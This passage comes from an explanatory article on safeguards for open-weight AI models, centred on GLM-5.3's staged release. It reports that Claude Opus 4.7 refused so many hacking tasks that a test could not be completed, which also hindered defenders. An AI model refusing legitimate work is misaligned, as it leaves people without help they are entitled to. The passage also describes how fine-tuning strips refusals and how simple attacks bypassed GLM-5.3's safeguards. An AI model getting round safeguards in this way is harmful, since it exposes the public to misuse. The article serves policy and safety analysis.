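It is also unclear how well the method works on large models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the models in the experiment. OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It roughly halved several sets of biology data in the training of gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. O'Brien and colleagues removed the flagged documents altogether, which may explain some of the difference.

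Filtering training data seems better suited to biology than to hacking. A pathogen's properties are facts that a developer can leave out, whereas a model learns to attack software partly by learning to write and debug it. According to Axios, Z.ai deliberately gave GLM-5.3 practice at finding vulnerabilities after its base model was complete. Removing hacking manuals from the original training data would not have stopped the model from learning this way.

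Filtering could also make structured access more precise. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could train a model without dangerous knowledge, then connect it to a database of that knowledge only when a trusted user needs it. The developer might publish the filtered weights and restrict access only to the database. Other people could build their own databases, so this would work only for information that is hard to find elsewhere.

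### Safeguards added to a finished model

Most other researchers try to build safeguards into a finished model so deeply that removing them costs almost as much as training a new one. The results have been disappointing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two leading defences against harmful fine-tuning and notes that researchers had already broken both with small changes to the attack. The defences' designers had also assumed that an attacker would have to train the model, which isn't always true. An extra layer of protection made one defence somewhat more robust.

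Weak testing has made some safeguards look better than they are. *TamperBench* (2026) observes that researchers often test only the original model, although fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress its refusals and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. Casper's survey says that testing every possible modification would take too much computing power. It also warns that even if a model resists thousands of steps of training, an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

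Most users won't attempt such an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many lack the skill or the incentive, and that the concern is about highly motivated people. But one of those people can publish a copy without safeguards for everyone else to download. A safeguard that stops 99 per cent of would-be attackers may therefore protect people only until one of the remaining 1 per cent shares a modified copy.

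Özcan and colleagues still consider built-in safeguards promising, though at an early stage, and note that people also get around the protections of closed models. After the bypass of June 2026, however, Anthropic could give every Claude Fable 5 customer a new classifier. If the publisher of an open-weight model releases a safer version, attackers will keep the old one.

### GLM-5.3's safeguards

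In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Europa Press' *Anthropic alerta de las medidas de seguridad del modelo chino GLM-5.3* (2026) put only the upper figure in its headline, but the lower one would hardly slow an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 64 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried three times would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

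Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its result doesn't show that other techniques would fail against Claude. But tests of GLM-5.2, the previous model, support Anthropic's view of GLM-5.3. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete the test. Those refusals would also hinder honest defenders, as Hugging Face found with other Claude models.

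Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Of these safeguards, only the training still affects a downloaded copy. Z.ai or another willing host can run the screening and monitoring, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave them out.

Stronger refusals would have made misuse less convenient for casual attackers, but they probably would not have stopped determined ones, since OpenAI removed almost all of gpt-oss's refusals with further training. gpt-oss was relatively safe to publish because its abilities were limited, but GLM-5.3 was less limited at hacking.

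### What a two-week delay can achieve

Z.ai used its two-week delay to test GLM-5.3 with selected security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights before. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months and studied how people used each version before publishing a larger one. Z.ai had much less time to learn from its partners.

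Two weeks is long enough to run standard tests, look for obvious failures, train the model to refuse more requests, and warn the maintainers of software in which the model has found flaws. But two weeks contain only ten working days, fewer than the 14 that OpenAI allowed for making any one of the changes its reviewers proposed. Repeating OpenAI's worst-case study properly would be difficult in that time, especially if the results raised more questions.

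Two weeks is far too short for other measures. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 chips, but a developer that filters data after training a model has to train a new one. Defenders can't repair much software in that time either. An extra two weeks would add only 7 to 12 per cent to the 4-to-7-month lead in hacking that AISI found.

Before its partners had finished testing, Z.ai also announced how long the delay would last. It may have been ready to postpone the release again if they found something alarming, but a planned date suggests it expected to publish. Axios reported that Z.ai would use the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards as well as test them. Anthropic's results a month later suggest that this work had little effect on what an attacker could do with the published weights.

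### The framework of November 2026

In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance on when developers should release weights. It covers only models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier, so that most open-weight development can continue as before. Tse, Galeev and colleagues leave out the risk of humans losing control of AI because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

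They want developers to begin before training, by filtering hazardous material from the data and estimating how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release, developers should:

- simulate tampering, including malicious fine-tuning, to find the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make
- give auditors full access to the weights and the model's internal workings
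- compare the model with existing tools and closed models to estimate its marginal risk
- repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, training methods, tools or form of release.

Tse and colleagues also argue that a developer should set a lower danger threshold for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because a host's safeguards reduce some of the risk, while a published model is available to every kind of attacker at once. Like Seger and colleagues in 2023, they would let the decision depend on how well society can withstand misuse. They give no formula for this judgement, so two developers could follow the guidance and reach different decisions about the same model.

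The developer then places the model in one of three zones. It can publish the weights of a *green* model, provided the risk would remain acceptable even if someone removed the safeguards. It should restrict or stage the release of a *yellow* model, for example by giving vetted researchers structured access or offering the model through an API while deciding whether to publish the weights. It should suspend the release of a *red* model. If a model turns out to be red after publication, only others can respond, such as sites that host copies and people who defend computer systems.

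The guidance is voluntary, but at least on paper it commits Z.ai, an important open-weight developer, to the view that some weights should stay private. It also recommends structured access for models that Z.ai might once have published immediately.

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release, but they don't give the results of Z.ai's safety evaluations or say which zone the model was in. Under their rule, a yellow model can become green only if its risk is acceptable without safeguards. Two weeks of testing could have shown that GLM-5.3 was less dangerous than Z.ai feared, but the delay could not have made the model any safer once someone removed its safeguards.
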